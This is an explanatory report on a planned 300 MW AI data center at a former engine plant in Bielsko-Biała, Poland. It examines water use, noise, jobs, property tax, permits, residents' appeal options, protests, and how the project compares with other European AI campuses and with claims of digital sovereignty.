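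DL Invest Group has publicly argued for the project mostly on the basis of benefits to the wider economy. In March, it said that industrial property with a good electricity supply could become part of Europe's digital infrastructure, and that this project could strengthen Poland's position in AI. The company also advertises heat recovery in its general marketing, but it does not appear to have named anyone in Bielsko-Biała who would use the heat. It also does not appear to have published figures for the site's water use, noise, permanent jobs or local taxes, so any estimate has to rely on comparable projects.

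The positions of the mayor and city council are also unclear. The council adopts zoning plans, and the mayor's office normally decides on environmental approvals and building permits. A mayor has good reason to say little about a developer's applications before ruling on them.

### Water

The liquid that cools the chips normally circulates in a closed loop, which the operator fills once and then tops up. Other equipment releases the heat into the outside air. Dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans, use almost no water. Evaporative coolers use less electricity but consume water whenever they run. A site can have a closed loop at the chips and evaporative coolers outside, so knowing that it uses liquid cooling is not enough to estimate how much water it will need.

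Evaporating a cubic meter of water removes about two-thirds of a megawatt-hour of heat. If evaporation removed all the heat, the site would use about 1,800 cubic meters of water a day at the planned first stage of 50 MW, and about 10,800 at an IT load of 300 MW.

PTI's *Hiperskalowe centra danych* (2025) quotes an estimate by the activist Tomasz Ciechomski that a campus planned at Reguły, near Warsaw, would use 14,500 cubic meters of water a day at peak with evaporative cooling, as much as 120,000 people need. Evaporating that much water would remove about 400 MW of heat, so the estimate only makes sense for a huge campus on its hottest day. At the same consumption per person, the first stage in Bielsko-Biała would use as much water as 15,000 people, and the full campus would use as much as 90,000 people, in a city of roughly 165,000.

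In Warsaw Business Journal's *Data center projects near Warsaw raise concerns among residents* (2026), developers countered that modern Polish data centers use closed loops, which limit water consumption, and can disturb neighbors less than warehouses do. Not every site uses closed loops. Microsoft (2025) states that its Polish data centers use direct evaporative cooling, in which incoming air passes through wet material before it reaches the servers.

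Even dry coolers do not guarantee low water use. The developer Sien Real plans a data center in Piaseczno, a town south of Warsaw, that might have 112 of them. Oladimeji (2026), in *Data Center Planned Near Warsaw, Poland, Sparks Local Protests*, reported that the center is expected to use as much water as housing for up to 3,000 people. This may be because some operators spray dry coolers with water on hot days.

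Dry cooling should work well in Bielsko-Biała because the liquid leaving GPUs is hot and southern Poland is fairly cool. If DL Invest chooses it, the first stage should not strain the city's water supply. The company could largely settle the argument over water by publishing a daily limit on its water use and accepting that limit as a condition of its environmental approval.

### Electricity and noise

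The first stage would mostly use the old factory's grid connection, so it is unlikely to leave homes short of power. Residents elsewhere in Poland also worry about their bills. Rzeczpospolita cites an EU Observer report that growing electricity use, including by more than 80 data centers, had raised Irish bills by €1.4 billion. But data centers use about a fifth of Ireland's electricity, while a 300 MW campus would use about 1.5% of Poland's. A single campus would have little effect on Polish bills, though dozens could raise them a lot.

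Noise may be a bigger local problem, and dry cooling makes it worse because it needs more fans. Residents in Piaseczno say each of the 112 coolers could have a sound power of up to 93 decibels. Decibels are logarithmic, so the coolers' combined sound power would be about 113 decibels. With all the fans at full speed and nothing blocking the sound, the noise would be about 65 decibels at 100 meters and just over 50 at 500 meters. Polish law limits industrial noise at single-family houses to 40 decibels at night.

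Fans can run more slowly on cool nights, and barriers and distance can reduce the noise further, so a data center with this much equipment can meet the limit if its designers plan for it. The nearest house in Piaseczno is only 35 meters away, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Centra danych rosną w Polsce. Inwestycje budzą protesty i pytania o przepisy* (2026). The Bielsko-Biała site is more than eleven times as large as the one in Piaseczno, which gives DL Invest more room to keep coolers away from homes, but its plan to reuse existing halls limits where the equipment can go.

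The Piaseczno project would also have 49 diesel generators and underground tanks for up to 1,280 cubic meters of fuel. The generators are for emergencies, so they matter less for everyday noise than the fans do. The first stage in Bielsko-Biała would need about 32 generators, plus spares, if each supplied 2.2 MW.

### Jobs and local tax

OX.pl's *Ważą się losy ludzi!* (2023) reported that the engine plant employed more than 800 people in February 2023, when its managers wanted to cut 300 jobs. The company went into liquidation in January 2024. By then 300 people had left, and OX.pl's *Fabryka do likwidacji* (2024) reported that the remaining workers would all lose their jobs by December.

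The data center will replace only a small share of those jobs. Poland's development ministry, Ministerstwo Rozwoju i Technologii (2026), credits the industry with about 41,000 jobs in 2025, when the country had about 101 data centers. That is about 400 jobs per data center, but the total almost certainly includes builders and suppliers as well as data center staff.

The plans for a smaller data center at Kajetany, near Warsaw, give a better idea of permanent staffing. It would have eight generators of 2.2 MW each, one of them a spare, and about 34 parking spaces. At the same ratio, the first stage in Bielsko-Biała, which would need 70 MW at peak, would have about 155. Parking is a crude measure, since visitors use some spaces and staff work in shifts. Staffing also grows more slowly than power, because one engineer can oversee a larger hall. Boosteroid, with servers in as many as 29 data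 centers, employs just over 130 people. A reasonable guess for the first stage is 50 to 150 permanent jobs.

DL Invest did not cause the job losses, since it bought the plant after production had stopped. A fairer comparison is between the data center and other possible uses of the halls. Another manufacturer would probably employ far more people in the same space, and a busy warehouse might too. Other businesses also operate on the site, and some of their jobs could be lost if the data center needed their buildings.

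The city's most dependable income from the project would be property tax. Polish cities can charge businesses up to about 35 złoty a year per square meter of building. If all 270,000 square meters of the old factory complex are floor space, the tax would be at most about 9.5 million złoty ($2.6 million) a year, plus a smaller amount for the land. However, most of this would be due even if the halls were used as warehouses. The tax does not normally apply to machines inside a building, so $1.4 billion of GPUs would not increase it. New buildings and some outdoor structures would.

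The project could also generate less national income tax than residents expect. The ministry told parliament that data centers qualify for grants and for the Polish Investment Zone, which gives companies income tax relief on new investments. It is unclear whether DL Invest or its joint venture has applied for either.

### Which approvals does a data center need?

Polish law has no single permit for data centers. A developer usually needs three kinds of approval:

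1. **Zoning.** The project has to fit the local plan. Where there is no plan, the developer needs a separate decision on building conditions. In a letter about telecoms, Ministerstwo Rozwoju i Technologii (2026) explained that after August 31, 2026, such decisions would generally have to follow a new general plan for the whole municipality.
2. **An environmental decision.** The project needs one if its equipment appears on either of two official lists. For projects on the stricter list, a full environmental assessment is compulsory. For those on the other, the authorities decide case by case.
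3. **A building permit.** Major conversion work needs a permit too. If the project requires an environmental decision, that has to come first.

Zoning rarely stops a data center. Ciechomski told Rzeczpospolita that developers can build them on land meant for services, as office buildings, or as warehouses or telecoms infrastructure. Neighbors often find out only when construction starts. Zoning should pose little difficulty at an old engine plant, since the land has long been in industrial use.

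The environmental rules that apply depend on parts of the data center, such as its fuel tanks and generators. Gmina Nadarzyn's *Decyzja Nr 10/2025* (2025) gives the underground diesel tanks as the official reason for the environmental procedure at Kajetany. The municipality consulted the regional environmental authority, the sanitary inspectorate and the state water company. The water company first questioned how the developer had classified the project, but all three then agreed that the project did not need a full assessment. The municipality approved it in July 2025, seven months after the application, with 39 conditions on matters such as fuel leaks, lighting and rainwater. Nobody with formal standing in the case commented on the evidence before the decision.

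The rules also cover generators that almost never run. In July, Deputy Climate Minister Dorożała (2026) told parliament that they do not distinguish emergency generators from ones that run continuously. The thresholds are based on thermal power, which is the energy in the fuel. A plant joins the case-by-case list at 25 MW, and a full assessment is compulsory at 300 MW.

Diesel generators turn about 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity, so the generators needed to back up the first stage in Bielsko-Biala would have a thermal power of about 175 MW. That requires an environmental decision but not automatically a full assessment. A full assessment becomes compulsory at 300 MW, which the campus would reach with about 120 MW of backup power, or roughly 86 MW of IT load. If the authorities count all the generators together, as they generally should for one connected project, the campus would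 need a full assessment well before it reached the size in the Argentum deal.

These rules also apply to a converted factory, because the thresholds apply to the equipment whether the building is old or new. Converting one can make approval easier, since the halls and roads already exist and the authorities may see less new harm. Baxtel lists the September permits but no environmental decision. The city may have issued one without much publicity, or the permits may cover preparatory work that does not need one.

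### What can residents appeal?

The environmental decision gives residents their best opportunity to challenge the project. Landowners can normally take part in the case if their land is within 100 meters of the project area, or if it is farther away but the project would seriously affect it. They have 14 days to appeal the decision to a local government appeals board, and can then go to the administrative courts. Because the campus covers more than 50 hectares, few homes may be within 100 meters of the halls.

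A full assessment gives residents more influence because anyone can comment during a public consultation, and established environmental organizations can join the case and appeal. Without a full assessment, a resident who lives 300 meters away and objects to the noise may have no formal say.

Usually, only the developer and the owners of land that the building would affect can appeal a building permit, first to the provincial governor and then to the courts. The normal deadline for challenging the September permits has probably passed. An owner whom the authorities wrongly left out of the case can ask them to reopen it within a month of learning about the decision.

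### The national protests and the new law

Residents oppose data centers in several places besides Bielsko-Biała. The best-organized campaign is in Piaseczno, where Sien Real wants to build on part of a former television-tube factory, so reusing industrial land does not guarantee local support. The group Stop Serwerowni Piaseczno has protested over water, noise and house prices. Residents have raised money for lawyers, petitioned for the removal of the deputy mayor and asked Prime Minister Donald Tusk for help. At a heated meeting in September, some called for officials to resign, according to Super Express (*„Do dymisji!” Gorąco na spotkaniu w sprawie data center pod Piasecznem*). Others defend the investment, according to Kasprzak (2026, *Centrum danych w Piasecznie. Mieszkańcy protestują*).

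Under local pressure, the developer at Reguły has provisionally agreed to move its buildings farther from homes. DL Invest could offer to do the same with coolers and generators, especially in later stages.

On November 6, demonstrators outside parliament chanted "Power for people, not for bots!" and called on the authorities to stop issuing building permits for large data centers. Some of the anger is about secrecy. In the village of Mory, near Warsaw, Rzeczpospolita found a construction sign that mentioned only a transformer station. When Adam Luboński, a member of parliament, asked the provincial governor about the data center there, the developer's law firm replied. The firm gave assurances about cooling water and generators, and wrote that the regional environmental authority had approved the project. In April, Luboński asked whether the governor had checked these statements. He had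 received no answer by November 20.

Piotr Kowalski, who runs the Polish Data Center Association, argued in parliament before the demonstration that online banking, telemedicine and public services all depend on data centers. The argument applies less directly to Argentum's project, which would rent out GPUs to AI companies that may have no connection with Poland.

The government wants more data centers. The development ministry calls them strategic and expects the power available to them to reach about 5 gigawatts by 2040. It is also working on new rules, which Rzeczpospolita describes as an effort to speed up investment and put the law in order. The climate ministry is considering changes to the environmental lists, and the digital ministry announced a review of permit procedures in April, according to Link Leaders' *Gateway Poland 2026* (2026). New rules may therefore not be stricter.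 The lawmakers who asked Dorożała about generators raised the possibility of reclassifying them, and an exemption for emergency equipment would remove one of the main triggers for a full assessment.

A new law is unlikely to cancel permits that DL Invest already holds. Polish law generally protects final permits, and a government that revoked them could face claims for compensation. New planning laws often let developers finish pending applications under the old rules. But parliament could impose new operating requirements on existing data centers, such as noise limits or reports on water use.

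A change in the law is more likely to affect the later stages, because DL Invest will need further approvals to expand from 50 MW toward 300 MW and may not apply for them until after the change. Depending on what parliament decides, those stages could face a compulsory assessment and a public consultation, both of which the first stage avoided, or a faster approval process than the present one.

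## How does the project compare with others in Europe, and would it make Europe more independent?

At 300 MW, the Bielsko-Biała campus would be one of the larger AI data centers planned in Europe, though companies have announced at least six bigger ones. Its 50 MW first stage would be smaller than a site the AI cloud company Nebius already runs in Finland. The project would do less for Europe's digital independence than DL Invest suggests, because an American company would run American chips there, probably for a foreign customer.

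### What does "independent" mean?

The joint announcement on Boosteroid's site ranks the project among Europe's largest "independent" AI computing deployments. Reuters used the same word for infrastructure providers such as Argentum, so the term most likely means that no hyperscaler owns the project.

That definition leaves out some of the biggest builders. Google is investing €13 billion in AI infrastructure in Finland, its largest single investment in Europe and about six times the value of the Argentum deal. The definition also covers only ownership, so a hyperscaler can still be the main user of an "independent" data center. If DL Invest is right about its unnamed customer, that would be true in Bielsko-Biała.

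### How does it compare with other plans?

The table lists comparable projects that no hyperscaler owns. Companies rarely say whether their megawatt figures refer to grid power or IT load, so small differences between the planned capacities mean little.

| Project | Developer | Planned | Running at last report | Chips | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielsko-Biała, Poland | DL Invest and Boosteroid, with Argentum | 300 MW | None | GB300 | Not named |
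| Narvik, Norway | Nscale | 230 MW, with 290 MW more intended | None (July 2026) | Includes Nvidia Rubin, due in 2027 | Microsoft |
| Three sites in Finland | Nebius | 455 MW | 75 MW | GB300 at the first site | Nebius's customers include Meta and Microsoft |
| Baltic campus, Poland | WBS Power | 3,200 MW | None | Not named | Not named |
| Polish AI gigafactory | A consortium led from the EU | About 60 MW (estimate) | None | Equivalent of at least 75,000 Nvidia H100s | Partly the EU and its member states |
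| Hrazdan, Armenia | Firebird | 300 MW | 15 MW (August 2026) | Nvidia B200 | Perplexity, among others |

When the companies announced their deal in May, at least four larger independent projects were already public. Euronews (2026) had reported on two of them in March: a 1.2 GW campus in Sines, Portugal, and a 350 to 750 MW campus in Strängnäs, Sweden. The others were WBS Power's Baltic campus and Nebius's 310 MW site in Lappeenranta, Finland.

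Two more followed, both in Finland. Pure Data Centres, a British developer, plans at least 550 MW at Seinäjoki, according to Power Technology's *Pure DC plans $1.72bn AI data centre campus in Finland* (2026). The French company Sesterce wants to turn a former paper mill at Jämsä into a 600 MW campus, as ServerNews' *Sesterce за €10 млрд переделает финскую бумажную фабрику в ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reported in October. Like DL Invest's plan, Sesterce's starts with an old factory, but its first stage alone would be 200 MW.

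"One of the largest" is therefore a fair description of the plan in Bielsko-Biała, at least for now, but not of its first stage. In Mikkeli, another Finnish town, the American chipmaker Cerebras has already started building the first 50 MW of a 165 MW campus, according to ServerNews' *Cerebras получит 165-МВт дата-центр в Финляндии* (2026).

The leading American sites are far larger. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* puts the biggest known AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW of IT load. The full Polish campus would have at most about a quarter of that.

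### Narvik and the gap between plans and machines

The Norwegian project shows how much can change after an announcement. In July 2025, Nscale (2025) presented it as Stargate Norway, with OpenAI planned as an early customer and 100,000 GPUs planned by the end of 2026. The planned capacity was 230 MW, with an ambition to add 290 MW. But the roughly $1 billion that Nscale and its Norwegian partner Aker had committed covered only a first phase of 20 MW, and later phases depended on signing customers.

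OpenAI never completed an agreement for the Stargate Norway data center. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that Microsoft agreed in April 2026 to rent 30,000 more chips there, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment. Nscale expects to deliver those chips in 2027, according to ArcticToday's *Nscale announces expanded deal with Microsoft in Norway* (2026).

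An independent analysis of satellite images in *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that cooling equipment on the first building looked complete on July 5. Epoch AI believed that no building was operating yet and projected 92 MW of IT load by the end of December. That may be optimistic, because the builder's contracts cover three buildings totaling 100 MW and run into 2027 (Fenstad, 2026, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*). Site preparation began by July 2023, so even with Microsoft as a customer, the first large block of capacity will have taken about three and a half years. DL Invest starts with halls and a substation, which should save some of that time.

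Nscale's other contracts show a similar gap. About 25,000 of the 461,000 GPUs in its customer agreements were active by August 31, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* had earlier reported about 25,000 running out of nearly 289,000, so Nscale added more than 170,000 GPUs to its contracts while the number running barely changed. Its site at Glomfjord, also in Norway, was six months late in October after cooling leaks and construction delays.

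The closest project in size belongs to Firebird, an American neocloud. Firebird opened an AI data center at Hrazdan in Armenia with 15 MW and 6,144 GPUs, and plans to reach 300 MW by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Крупнейшая в СНГ ИИ-фабрика NVIDIA появится в Армении* (2026). It built the first stage in six months but still has to find electricity for the remaining 285 MW. Even so, Firebird is ahead of the Polish project, which has no GPUs running and no named customer.

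### Nebius

Nebius is the most useful comparison for Argentum because it is also a neocloud and is building a site of almost the same planned size at Lappeenranta, Finland. The first capacity there is due in 2027. Nebius expanded its first Finnish data center, at Mäntsälä, to 75 MW early in 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Nebius builds 310 MW AI factory in Finland*. Mäntsälä has Europe's first working GB300 racks, the system Argentum wants to install in Poland.

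Nebius also plans a second data center of up to 70 MW at Mäntsälä, which brings the Finnish total to 455 MW. ServerNews' *Nebius наращивает мощности в Европе, строя и арендуя дата-центры* (2026) lists further projects, including 240 MW at Béthune in France and 22 MW each in Estonia and at Harlow in England. At its smaller sites, Nebius mostly rents space in other companies' buildings, as Argentum would in Poland.

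Nebius therefore had a working site, large customers and experience with the same hardware before it announced a 310 MW campus, while Argentum had none of these in Europe when it announced its 300 MW project. Nebius's plans also suggest that a large campus needs few staff. It expects about 100 permanent jobs at Lappeenranta, according to Deutsche Börse's *Nebius to construct 310 MW AI factory in Finland*. If Bielsko-Biała needs a similar number at full size, the first stage would probably employ fewer than 100 people.

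### The Polish market

The full campus would greatly expand Poland's data center capacity. According to the Warsaw Business Journal, Warsaw, the country's largest data center hub, had 159 MW across 28 data centers in the second quarter of 2026, an average of less than 6 MW each. Another 156 MW was planned.

Poland has only 2% of Europe's data center capacity, as Rzeczpospolita's *Polska ma jedną trzecią mocy centrów danych w regionie* (2026) reported in September. Europe had about 14,784 MW in 2025, according to industry figures cited by Euronews, so Poland's share would be about 300 MW. On this rough estimate, the Argentum project would double the country's capacity.

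Even so, it would not be Poland's largest project if others go ahead. WBS Power (2026) plans a 3.2 GW campus at Lublewo, near the Baltic coast, in four stages of 800 MW. Running at full load around the clock, the campus would use about 16% as much electricity as Poland consumes today. WBS Power says it has secured grid connection conditions for the entire 3.2 GW, while DL Invest has not announced any for 300 MW. But WBS Power has not named a customer or a chip supplier, and it describes its own role as providing energy infrastructure. It expects the first data center to open around 2028 or 2029, about when the first stage in Bielsko-Biała could plausibly open.

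DL Invest has a partner for 300 MW but a known connection for only 82 MW, while WBS Power has the opposite problem. Gate Cloud's planned 200 MW project in western Poland could also compete with DL Invest for customers, equipment and engineers.

The Polish government also wants an "AI gigafactory", a large computing center under an EU program. Its presentation, *Polska Gigafabryka AI* (gov.pl, 2026), describes a center with more than 75,000 GPUs and an investment of about €3 billion. That GPU count isn't directly comparable with Argentum's reported 47,000, because the program measures capacity in equivalents of the H100, an older and slower Nvidia chip.

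According to Epoch AI's figures, Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that runs Blackwell chips, has the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s on 824 MW of IT load, or about 1,240 per megawatt. By this rough conversion, the gigafactory would need only about 60 MW, and the first stage in Bielsko-Biała would have the equivalent of about 62,000 H100s. If Argentum installs all 47,000 of its GPUs, they would equal nearly 130,000 H100s, more than the gigafactory's minimum.

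### The case for digital independence

In May, Leszczyński said the platform would support "Europe's digital independence", EuropaProperty reported. DL Invest Group had written in March that large data centers in Poland give the country regulatory oversight and legal control, and make its digital systems more resilient.

The location matters because Polish authorities can inspect the site, Polish courts can enforce orders there, and EU data protection law applies to personal data that companies process there. Local ownership also helps, because if Argentum failed or left, DL Invest would still have the halls, the cooling and the grid connection, and could bring in another operator.

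The argument that the project would make Europe more independent is strongest for private AI clouds. A hospital could train an open-source model on patient records in Bielsko-Biała and run it there. The records would stay in Poland, and the hospital would not have to send them to OpenAI or Google. It would also keep a working copy of the model, which no foreign supplier could withdraw.

Polish hospitals and banks could adapt open models using little of the campus. One percent of a 300 MW IT load would power about 1,350 GB300 GPUs, enough for many of these institutions. But the unnamed main customer may use all the capacity, and none of the companies has announced a reserved share for Polish users.

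### The case against

Argentum is an American company, so US authorities can demand data it controls in Poland. The CLOUD Act of 2018 allows them, with a valid legal order, to require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Boosteroid has its headquarters in Texas, so the law probably covers it as well. DL Invest is Polish, but it is the landlord, and landlords normally have no access to their tenants' data.

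The practical risk depends on the service. If a hospital rents whole machines, runs its own software and holds the encryption keys, Argentum may have little readable data to hand over. It will have more if it manages the AI service itself. CLOUD Act orders apply to particular investigations, and companies can contest them in court, so the US government does not get open access to everything on the site. EU law also restricts the transfer of personal data in response to foreign orders, which could leave Argentum with conflicting duties. A cautious hospital might choose a European operator instead.

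The chips create a deeper dependence, because the US government controls their export. Firebird needed an American license before it could bring advanced Nvidia chips to Armenia. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited Poland's imports of advanced AI chips, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. If the US imposed a new restriction, GPUs already in Bielsko-Biała would keep working, but it would be harder to replace them or add more.

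The money may be American too. If US lenders seized the chips after a default, Poland would keep a building without the computers.

The main customer will probably be foreign as well. Berłowski reported in June that DL Invest counted global AI companies among its clients. DL Invest's March text lists attracting global hyperscalers as one of the benefits of digital sovereignty, and presents the site as meeting the standards of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. But attracting hyperscalers conflicts with digital sovereignty, because Polish companies could not use the capacity that a hyperscaler rented.

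Narvik is a useful precedent. Nscale and its partners promised "sovereign" infrastructure, priority access for Norwegian startups and researchers, and surplus capacity for public and private users in the region. Less than nine months later, Microsoft was the main customer. It is unclear what happened to the promise of priority access. Commercial owners rent to whoever can sign the largest and safest contract, which in Europe is often an American company.

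### What does the EU mean by sovereign computing?

The gigafactory program is the EU's most concrete policy on European independence. The EU wants seven gigafactories, four medium-sized and three large. EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing organization, is to choose the consortia that build and run them. Contracts are expected in early 2027 and the first services in 2028.

The EU and the member states promise to buy AI services from a consortium for five years in each of two phases, but the EU will not pay for construction. The purchases can equal up to 34% of what the consortium invests in computing equipment. For a medium-sized project such as Poland's, they could total €1 billion, half of it from the EU budget. The consortium still carries the risk, but guaranteed public purchases would help it borrow.

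A consortium's leader must have its headquarters in the EU, be under EU control and have experience with data centers and AI services. EuroHPC will also score bids on their use of European technology and their contribution to EU sovereignty. The program does not require European chips, which would be hard to find at this scale. In practice, the EU is trying to secure control over the operator and access for European users, while accepting dependence on American hardware.

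Argentum could not lead such a consortium, and Boosteroid probably could not either. DL Invest would meet the ownership rule but has never run a data center, so it would need a partner that has, preferably a European one. The three companies do not appear to have announced a bid.

Nebius comes closer to the EU's idea of independence because it is based in Amsterdam. But it also relies on American chips and customers, and Nvidia agreed in March to invest $2 billion in it, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in Nebius for New Data Center Deal* (2026). Complete independence is not a realistic standard for any of these projects.

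The Bielsko-Biała site would meet a narrower standard of independence. No hyperscaler would own it, the building would belong at least partly to a Polish company, and Polish and EU law would apply. Europe would not control the operator or the chips, and probably not who uses most of the computing. The partners could give Europe more control by reserving a few megawatts for European hospitals, banks and researchers, and by letting a European company run that part of the site.
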